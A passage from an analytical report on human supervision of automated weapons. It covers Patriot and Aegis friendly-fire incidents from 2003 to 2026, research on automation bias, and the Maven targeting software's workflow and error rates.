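The two wrongful engagements are the errors that remained after people had a chance to intervene. Robert Riggs, the reporter who lived with a Patriot battalion, described two occasions during the invasion when officers held fire on tracks that the computer had labelled as missiles. The computer's error rate was therefore higher than one in 20,500. Nobody knows how much higher, so nobody can work out from the record what share of the computer's mistakes the operators caught.

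An additional check would have to stop about 95 per cent of the errors that got past the crews in 2003, while letting through every shot at a real missile, to cut the share of wrongful engagements from 18 per cent to 1 per cent. A check that stopped half of those errors would leave one engagement in ten wrongful.

### Why people supervise machines badly

Psychologists had studied this kind of supervision long before 2003. Hawley and colleagues summarised the research for air defence officers and described several ways such supervision fails.

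One problem is that vigilance declines. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down readings without thinking about what they mean. No one can stay vigilant for anywhere near Vane's "23 hours and 59 minutes".

A second problem is the loss of situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and predicting what it will do next. People who only monitor a process miss much of the understanding they would gain by controlling it by hand. They notice faults later and take longer to respond because they have to work out what is happening. Over time they also lose the skills they would need to take over.

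For an air defence operator, the third part matters most. An operator who has followed a track since it appeared may know that it came from a friendly airfield and has kept a steady course. One who looks up when an alarm sounds sees a missile symbol and a countdown, and has much more to work out from the same display in the same time.

Automation bias is a separate problem, because even a fully alert operator can trust a machine that is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, when they follow a machine's wrong advice. Relying on a machine's decisions can also make people pay less attention to evidence that contradicts them.

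These problems get worse as the machine improves. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed. Operators learn to check when they see false alarms every day, but they have little reason to if they see only one in a career. When failures are frequent, however, people stop trusting the system, and their trust recovers slowly. The crew of Echo battery may have lost trust overnight, since they reportedly ignored 15 missile symbols the day after Nathan White's death. If one of those symbols had been a real missile, the people Echo was defending could have been killed.

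The Patriot project was named for vigilance, but vigilance explains the two shootdowns less well than the other mechanisms do, because both crews noticed the track and responded quickly. Poor situation awareness fits the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado and the tactical director who lost track of the batteries' mode. Automation bias fits both cases, since the units confidently accepted the computer's label. The distinction is useful when choosing a remedy, because shorter shifts and louder alarms would improve vigilance but would not help a crew that is already alert but mistaken.

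Training can counteract only some of this. Simulators are useful only for faults their designers know about, and the dangerous situations are often ones nobody has seen before. Hawley and colleagues also warn that early automated systems may have worked well partly because their supervisors had once done the job by hand, which later operators will not have done.

### Experiments on trust in automated advice

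In laboratory studies, researchers can vary the machine's advice while keeping everything else the same. Tests of a simple decision aid for retargeting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles showed that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance and could lead to automation bias. In a study of missile strike planning, people under time pressure consulted the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved problems.

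A much larger experiment used a task close to the one that went wrong in 2003. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

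After most answers, participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was wrong about half the time, so it contradicted the participant in only about half of those rounds. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

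Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. The predicted chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those at the top. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Very few participants scored near the top, however, so the estimate for that group is less certain than the one for the middle.

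Other results are more relevant to air defence. Harder images raised the rate of switching after an algorithm's advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. People who had got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every round wrong. This is consistent with Hawley's view that skilled operators are better able to resist a machine's mistakes, but it could also mean that confident people ignore all advice.

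The experiment measures reliance better than excessive reliance. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, even though those rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested. The main measure also counts every changed answer, although a change was a mistake only when the advice was wrong.

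Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who would do such a task, because there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ. This is doubtful for Patriot crews, who train for months on their system, work in teams under orders, and may believe that a missile is about to hit them. Their training could make them more sceptical than the public, or less sceptical, as the Army's training before 2003 seems to have done. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people often defer to automated advice on aircraft identification than evidence of how often a trained crew would.

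### Patriot and Aegis as a test of training and doctrine

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare two services that used similar technology differently: the Army with Patriot and the Navy with Aegis. If training and culture caused the Patriot shootdowns, the two services should have had different results.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) finds that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things, from identifying tracks automatically to firing unless someone intervenes, but that the services used these capabilities differently. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when the system was in an autonomous mode, and taught them that equipment such as IFF (identification friend or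 foe) might fail. CSET concludes that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

Both approaches led to disaster. The crew of the Vincennes disbelieved or overlooked correct information from Aegis, while the Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer. CSET therefore claims only that organisations can use similar technology in different ways, each with its own risks, and not that the Navy's approach is safer.

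The comparison supports that modest conclusion, but it does not isolate the effect of training and doctrine, because the cases differed in too many other ways. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave only seconds for a decision. The Army manual that CSET cites gives this lack of time as the reason for limited human involvement, so the preference for automatic fire was partly a response to the mission. The crew of the Vincennes faced an aircraft and had about four minutes. CSET excludes time pressure, workload, stress and task difficulty from the scope of its study, but these are among the most important differences between the cases.

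Aegis and Patriot differed more in their technology than the list of modes suggests. An Aegis crew can switch on separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks. This gives its officers more of the "decision leverage points" that Hawley found lacking in Patriot. A cruiser's combat centre also has room for a large team, whereas a Patriot control station has two people at consoles. The Navy's apparent preference for human judgement may partly reflect the space and staff available.

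Another problem is that CSET's main evidence for the Navy's attitude is a training manual from September 1991, more than three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The manual's warnings about faulty equipment may have been a reaction to the disaster, so they are weak evidence of what the crew had learned beforehand. CSET also quotes a passage that is not especially cautious, in which sailors are instructed to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the same reasoning.

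CSET also could not compare accident rates, because neither service has published how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked while ready to fire. Without those figures, one shootdown by an Aegis ship and two by Patriot units cannot show which approach is safer.

A fairer test would compare crews who used the same equipment in the same war. Riggs's account of Echo and Alpha comes closest, though it is the work of one reporter and covers only three decisions. In that account, officers with the same equipment decided differently when they had more time or a new reason for doubt.

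### How far more operator control can go

Most of these findings seem to favour giving operators more control. Hawley, who has criticised Patriot's automatic mode for decades, nevertheless thinks air defences need such a mode for saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires many missiles at once. People who have to approve every shot could be overwhelmed, and so could people who supervise an automatic system but distrust it and keep interfering.

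Suppose a missile arrives every five seconds and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each track. After a minute, 12 missiles have arrived and the operator has checked four. If the system waits for approval, it has not fired at the other eight. Three operators could keep up if the work could be divided evenly among them, but they would still need reliable information about each track, and the missiles would have to keep arriving at five-second intervals.

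Caution can be risky even against a few missiles. In 2003 an operator cautious enough to prevent both wrongful engagements might also have hesitated over one of the nine real missiles. The two shootdowns killed three people, while the Scud that hit the barracks near Dhahran in 1991 killed 28. Many missiles land without killing anyone, so these figures do not show which error is worse, but they do show that commanders cannot judge an operator's performance by friendly fire alone.

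Hawley says current systems occupy a "dangerous middle ground" because they are not reliable enough to work alone and people are not good enough at supervising them. He recommends what he calls prudent use. Crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely, and they should train on difficult cases. Developers should test designs with expert operators early enough to change them. Hawley does not explain how a commander should decide during a battle when to switch to automatic.

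Bode and Watts draw a more radical conclusion from much the same evidence. They argue that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, human control is real only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the system's choices. They want international law to require this for each decision to attack. They agree with Hawley that training is necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

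The crew that shot down the Tornado would have failed this test. The Army had not taught them that the computer confused aircraft with missiles, and they had no view of the wider airspace. But even a well-trained crew with that view would fail it during a saturation attack, because nobody can question a dozen choices a minute. Applied strictly, the test would rule out automatic fire in the situation where Hawley considers it most necessary. Bode and Watts could reply that armed forces should not rely on weapons that people cannot control, but a city or base under missile attack may have no other defence.

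One compromise is to require approval for each shot when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and to allow automatic fire when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft. This would have suited Iraq in 2003, where Patriot seldom faced more than a few missiles at a time. It works less well when missiles and aircraft arrive together, and the Defense Science Board expected that Patriot would have to defend against both at once in future wars.

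Commanders can also reduce mistakes without asking more of the operator by keeping friendly aircraft out of areas where batteries may fire automatically, as the Board's proposed safe corridors would do. If half as many aircraft flew within a battery's reach, there would be roughly half as many chances to misidentify one, and the battery could still react as fast. But corridors protect pilots only if the people who plan them know where the batteries are and what their computers classify as a threat.

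## Patriot and friendly fire since 2004

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army changed who could order a Patriot to fire, how the battalion made that decision and what its crews practised. It also invested in better identification equipment, networks and radars. The same kinds of mistake recurred in the first large test of the reforms, in 2006, and were still occurring in tests a decade later. A ship's captain ordered the best-documented shootdown of a friendly aircraft since then, which did not involve Patriot.

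### Who may order a shot

During the invasion, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. When a battery is tracking an aircraft, this rule brings in a controller who may know which friendly pilots are nearby.

There is often no time to ask for permission before firing at a ballistic missile, so the Air Force would have to give permission in advance for anything the battery identifies as one. That permission would also cover an aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a missile.

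The Army also tried to improve decisions inside the battalion by adding a Fire Coordination Center to its command post. Hawley compared it in 2007 to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a large team shares the work. If the idea succeeded, it would order shots in place of the battery's control station and the older battalion centre. In effect, the air defence branch was admitting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an air battle. The new centre had to give its staff a better understanding of the airspace in time for them to act on it. These aims conflict because each extra person who contributes information also has to pass it on, which takes time.

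### The PDB-6 test

The Army wrote the software package Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) largely to correct the faults of 2003. It tested PDB-6 together with the new coordination centre, after a training period from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers performed.

The team warned before the test began that the unit was completing its training events on schedule, but that individuals and crews were not reaching the required standard. Trainers paid too little attention to air battles, the focus of the test, and gave soldiers poor feedback afterwards. Hawley's team had already described these problems in a report on Patriot training.

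During the test, crews again engaged friendly aircraft. The conditions that lead to such mistakes also returned: the system dropped tracks or matched them to the wrong objects, and units lost their network connections. Hawley calls these events "all-too-frequent", which is too vague to compare with the two wrongful engagements of 2003. The poor training also makes the result hard to interpret, because a well-prepared unit might or might not have made the coordination centre work. The test did show that the new software and centre could not make up for badly trained soldiers.

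The Army Evaluation Center similarly found that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Yet the request to release the software to units mostly left out the problems with human performance and training. Hawley, who had a stake in having his advice followed, took this as proof that officials still played down such problems. The Evaluation Center's finding makes his complaint more credible because the center is part of the Army.

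This is partly explained by how the Army organises its tests. It classed soldiers' performance under "supportability", alongside maintenance, and not as part of the system's performance. Testers wanted to measure the operators' effect on the system mostly through questionnaires. But operators who are new to a function may not recognise what is lacking, so they can sincerely report no problems. For a supervised weapon, a more useful measure would be how many of the computer's wrong classifications the crew caught, and how many correct shots they stopped by mistake.

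### What Hawley thought had changed by 2017

Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with several improvements. He thought the most important was its acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, and its training now included incidents like those of 2003. Instructors taught soldiers how to question the system to confirm or reject its label for a track.

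He did not think this was enough. The Army had not substantially lengthened training and had added most of the new material to old courses. In tests of later software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events went "off-script" in ways operators had not practised. This suggests that crews had learned more about the particular errors of 2003 than about doubting the system in general.

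Hawley contrasts Patriot units with what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, which handle dangerous and unpredictable work with few accidents. Their members stay wary even when everything seems normal. He judged that Patriot units did not meet this standard before 2003 and still did not in 2017. He adds that such organisations often have to build a culture that conflicts with that of the larger institution. In the Army's case, that would mean keeping experienced operators at their consoles when the personnel system would normally move them.

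Hawley also criticises procurement. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements first and leaves most of the serious evaluation until development is nearly complete. If a test then shows that operators cannot supervise the system, there is seldom money or time to redesign it. He saw the same practice in the programmes to replace Patriot's components.

### New equipment and the faults of 2003

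Three pieces of equipment address different weaknesses that the inquiries found.

Mode 5 is an encrypted form of IFF that replaces Mode 4, which performed badly in 2003. Each reply carries a number unique to the aircraft, and a more advanced version also sends the aircraft's position. Before firing, a battery can send a special query that a transponder answers even if the pilot has left it on standby. Mode 5 is a better safeguard than Mode 4 against jamming, weak signals and transponders left on standby. It does not work if the transponder has no power, which the RAF considered the most likely reason the Tornado did not reply.

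The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) addresses the isolation of the batteries by linking radars and launchers that used to work separately. One command post can combine the tracks from all the radars and fire a launcher using another unit's radar.

A second radar helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two radars displays a false missile during one minute in 10,000. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one in the same minute only once in 100 million minutes. If half of the false tracks on one radar come from interference that also affects the other, both will show one once in 20,000 minutes, so the second radar only halves the risk. Radars of different types in different places are therefore more useful than several identical ones side by side. A network can also spread an error if it passes on one unit's wrong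 label without the underlying data, because every command post will then have the same wrong label.

An early version of IBCS did badly in a 2016 trial with soldiers because its software was unstable, and the Army approved full-rate production only in 2023. Poland has since fielded the system with its Patriots, and the United States has chosen it to run the defence of Guam, according to Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026). The article praises the system's record in flight tests, which are good evidence that IBCS can guide an interceptor with data from a distant radar. But a test against a target drone reveals little about whether a tired crew would recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

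The third item is a new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), which the Army approved for initial production in 2025. Patriot's existing radar watches one sector at a time, whereas LTAMDS has three fixed antennas that together cover 360 degrees. It helps identification mainly by detecting objects earlier, which gives the crew longer to watch them before deciding. Better radar data may also reduce the number of false or misclassified tracks. But a radar measures an object's position and movement, so it cannot establish whose aircraft it is.

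### A suspected Patriot in Ukraine

Ukraine lost one of its first F-16s on 26 August 2024, during a large Russian missile and drone attack, and the pilot, Oleksii Mes, died. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, alleged that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot the aircraft down because units had failed to coordinate. Her claim was not the finding of an investigation.

If she was right, automation's role would still be unclear. The battery might have fired automatically, or an operator might have approved the shot after the computer misclassified the F-16. Or an operator might have been aiming at a real missile near the jet. These possibilities call for different remedies, so the case can't count as evidence for or against automatic fire.

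### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

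The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two returning jets as "unknown" and then mistook the first for an anti-ship missile.

Several pieces of equipment that might have corrected the mistake were faulty, according to the investigation findings reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old data, and sometimes it did not show Mode 5 replies or match them to the right tracks. The people on watch did not know it was failing. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks, and was down for about three hours earlier that evening. The crew had reduced the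 ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters that the crew did not know about the IFF fault. Suppose friendly aircraft answer an IFF query 98 per cent of the time and missiles never do. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the ship's equipment displays only half the replies it receives, the crew will see no answer from 51 per cent of friendly aircraft, and silence is only about twice as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. A crew that believes its IFF is working will treat this weak evidence as strong. The same thing happened with the Tornado, although the fault was in the aircraft.

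The Gettysburg was also poorly prepared to work with the carrier. It was in charge of the whole carrier group's air defence, but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew did not take part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. When commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to hunt incoming drones and missiles, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to express concern.

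The people supervising the shooting were slow to stop it once it had started. The carrier group's lawyer noticed that the display now showed friendly tracks where it had shown a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so even a quick order might not have prevented the second.

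The investigation blamed the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose). It also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved him about a month after the incident. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a press summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists inadequate joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the captain's understanding of the situation strongly enough. The summary leaves out the faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". Replacing the captain, who was responsible for the order, would not have fixed that problem on other ships. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults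 in Aegis since the incident.

The Gettysburg case makes it seem less likely that a larger team will solve Patriot's problem. The Army had modelled its Fire Coordination Center on a centre like the Gettysburg's, where the captain lost track of the situation and, according to the investigation, the team was unable to help him regain it. More people can catch an error if one of them has better information and speaks up, but aboard the Gettysburg they shared the false belief that the equipment was working.

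### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Jennings (2026) noted in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire’, crews eject* that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had named the unit that fired.

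Early rumours blamed a ground-based missile system, and Patriot was an obvious candidate because Kuwait owns it. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) found this plausible. In a video, one of the F-15Es spins towards the ground with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. This damage, and the survival of everyone aboard, fit small missiles fired from behind better than a large missile from the ground, though TWZ did not rule out the latter.

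Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by September, experts who studied images of the wreckage had concluded that an F/A-18's missile hit at least one of the jets. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses to friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the shooter.

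The most likely explanation is therefore that a Kuwaiti pilot fired, though neither government has confirmed it. CENTCOM's phrase "air defenses" could include fighters, since they defend airspace too. If a pilot did fire, that would weaken one argument for new equipment. Defense.info claims that IBCS would probably have prevented the incident, but it assumes that operators on the ground fired. A better picture in a ground command post would have helped only if someone had passed it to the pilot in time.

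Another American fighter, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the pilot ejected and survived. Two days later CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. The pilot may have ejected to escape an approaching missile, as the crew of the first F/A-18 did near the Gettysburg. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) treats the finding as confirmation of friendly fire.

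Iran's military had already said that a second F-16 fired by mistake, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. CENTCOM's statement supports the claim that an American aircraft was responsible but does not confirm that it was an F-16. A full investigation is under way, and there is no public account of what the other pilot saw or how the weapon's target was chosen.

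### What errors by pilots imply

These cases make it harder to blame friendly fire mainly on automatic weapons. The Gettysburg's captain chose to fire. If the reports from Kuwait are right, a pilot mistook three large fighters for enemy aircraft or drones in a single engagement. Putting a person in charge of each shot is not enough to prevent such mistakes. A critic of automation needs to show that machines make them more often than people with the same information would.

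The public record does not include the figures needed for that comparison, which are the same ones needed to compare Patriot with Aegis. A fair comparison would also have to account for speed. A fighter pilot may be able to fly closer to a slow drone and look at it, while a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot do anything similar.

The pilots' errors do not rule out automation as a cause either. Pilots also depend on radar, IFF and data links, and a person who fires because of a wrong symbol has made an error that began in the equipment. This happened aboard the Gettysburg, but it is not yet known whether it happened in Kuwait or Hormuz.

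Software errors can also spread further than a pilot's. A pilot who misidentifies an aircraft can keep firing only until the jet runs out of missiles, but a fault in classification software exists in every battery that uses it. It can produce the same mistake in several places on the same night, as it reportedly did with the two F/A-18s in 2003. Once engineers understand a fault, however, they can correct the software everywhere, which isn't possible with pilots' judgement. The Navy is trying to make such a correction to Aegis.

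Errors by pilots weaken the broad claim that a human decision is a safeguard in itself, but they do not weaken the narrower case against automatic fire where friendly aircraft are common and real missiles are rare.

### Patriot in the 2026 war

The Iran war put missiles, drones and friendly aircraft in the same airspace, as the Defense Science Board had expected. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged since February and attributes none of these cases to Patriot. This is better than in 2003, but it is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because the military has not published the figures needed to calculate an error rate. POGO, an American watchdog group, notes that official statements have been limited and that public knowledge of how US forces performed is incomplete.

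The best-documented failure occurred before dawn on 9 March 2026, when an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain injured 32 people on the ground and damaged about 60 homes. CENTCOM said that an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood and called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said that it had intercepted a drone, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Bahrain also denied any malfunction. Neither government provided evidence of a drone.

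*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair of the Middlebury Institute in California, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the interceptor came from an American battery about 7 km away. A video shows the smoke trail of one interceptor climbing steeply, then a second interceptor flying much lower. The second is about 240 metres up when it disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later.

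The video continues for about 19 seconds after the flash, but the sound of the explosion is never heard. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the explosion must have been more than 6.4 km from the camera. The damaged homes were 7.4 km away, and the sound from there would have taken almost 22 seconds to arrive.

The damage also suggests a Patriot. An Iranian Shahed drone normally explodes when it hits something and leaves a clear point of impact, but this damage was spread over several streets. Fragments punctured a house 120 metres further along the interceptor's path. Lewis and colleagues think the missile was probably a PAC-2, an older Patriot interceptor with an 84 kg warhead. Three outside experts whom Reuters consulted found no reason to dispute their conclusion.

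It is less certain why the missile flew there. The researchers considered four explanations, and the answer determines whether better supervision could have helped.

| Explanation | Type of failure | What the crew could have done |
|---|---|---|
| One of two interceptors malfunctioned | Mechanical | Destroyed it in flight, if they noticed in time |
| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone | Risky decision to fire over homes | Held fire or waited for a safer angle |
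| The battery fired at a false radar return | Wrong information | Checked the track against another sensor |
| The interceptor missed, and a drone exploded over the homes | Failed interception | Little after launch |

Lewis and colleagues favour the first explanation because the two interceptors took such different paths. Patriots have gone astray before. One hit a farm in Qatar in 2007, and *Houthis Fire 7 Ballistic Missiles into Saudi Arabia* (Shaikh, 2018) describes a video of another turning sharply and hitting the ground near a residential area. The fourth explanation is the least likely, since it requires a drone to explode in mid-air just as the Patriot passed overhead.

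If the missile malfunctioned, approval before launch would not have prevented the explosion, because the crew would have approved a reasonable shot. They could have intervened only after launch. The flash came about 11 or 12 seconds later, and in that time someone would have had to see that the second missile was off course, decide that it was safer to destroy it than to let it fly on, and send the command.

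## Software that proposes targets, from Project Maven to the Iran war

A Patriot crew judges an object that is already in the air. In a planned bombing campaign, people start choosing targets much earlier, sometimes years before the attack, and a commander has to approve each strike. They should have far more time for checking than an air defence crew has, but armed forces have bought software to speed up the work and have used much of the time it saves to attack more targets.

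The 2026 war with Iran is the largest known example of the use of software that proposes targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces, with help from a platform called the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab.

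### From data to an order to strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven's users would find and attack an enemy missile launcher beside a warehouse.

The software first combines drone video, radar images, intercepted communications and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at CENTCOM, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model searches the images for objects it has learned to recognise and draws a yellow box around any it finds, such as a launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the target is a person, there may be no distinctive object to detect, so software may instead score people on their contacts and habits. Both methods produce a list of candidates, which the software can rank.

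Staff then check what each candidate target is, whether the law of war permits an attack on it and who else is nearby. For a target that passes, the software compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes the best match. It can also suggest a direction of attack and a munition, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Once a commander approves the strike, a user can send the order from the same screen and watch the result on video.

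| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Merges the feeds on one map | Choose where to send sensors |
| Detect or score | Labels objects or scores people | Confirm or reject the label |
| Rank | Suggests targets and priorities | Set the priorities and edit the list |
| Review | Summarises documents, flags some inconsistencies | Check identity, lawfulness and risk to civilians |
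| Match a weapon | Proposes aircraft, munition and route | Choose among the options |
| Approve | Passes on the order | A commander must authorise the strike |
| Assess | Displays video of the result | Judge the damage |

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The human checks before that decision are less fixed, and some, such as a review by a specialist in civilian harm, are optional.

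How much the software contributes also depends on the kind of target. Planners choose deliberate targets in advance, usually fixed sites from lists that intelligence staff built over years. Other targets appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel. In the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the Pentagon's targeting AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. When a site is already on a list, the software mainly helps staff rank it, match it with a weapon and move it towards approval.

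### Maven's growth since 2017

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work. An early problem was that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. Satellites collect even more imagery. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Analysts can use a model that labels vehicles and people to decide where to look first.

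Google was an early partner but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter against the project, as Democracy Now! recounts. Palantir, the data company behind MetaConstellation, took over. The name Project Maven still covers the whole programme, including the recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which military staff see the models' output and plan strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to require eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

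Large language models came next, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Such models let analysts question the system in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Claude was still in use on Maven during the Iran war, although Anthropic and the Pentagon had by then fallen out over the terms of its use.

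Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but this assumes that Palantir's claim of a doubling every six months is correct and still holds. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme in its budget.

The military's record-keeping has lagged behind its use of AI in targeting. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without it.

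### What the speed and staffing figures measure

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET, and CSIS quotes it as the best public measure of Maven's productivity.

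It measures output per person. An exercise can show how quickly a small team moves targets through the system, but is a poor test of how often the team would bomb the wrong building in a real city, where records are out of date and people hide what they do. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but cites no measurement of either.

Other speed figures have weaker sources. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times as fast as before, but there is no public test of this.

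Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. An analyst who checks 1,000 of Maven's labels in ordinary conditions would therefore have about 400 errors to find. The models have probably improved since then. The figures cover object recognition in images, so they do not apply to a site already on a target list.

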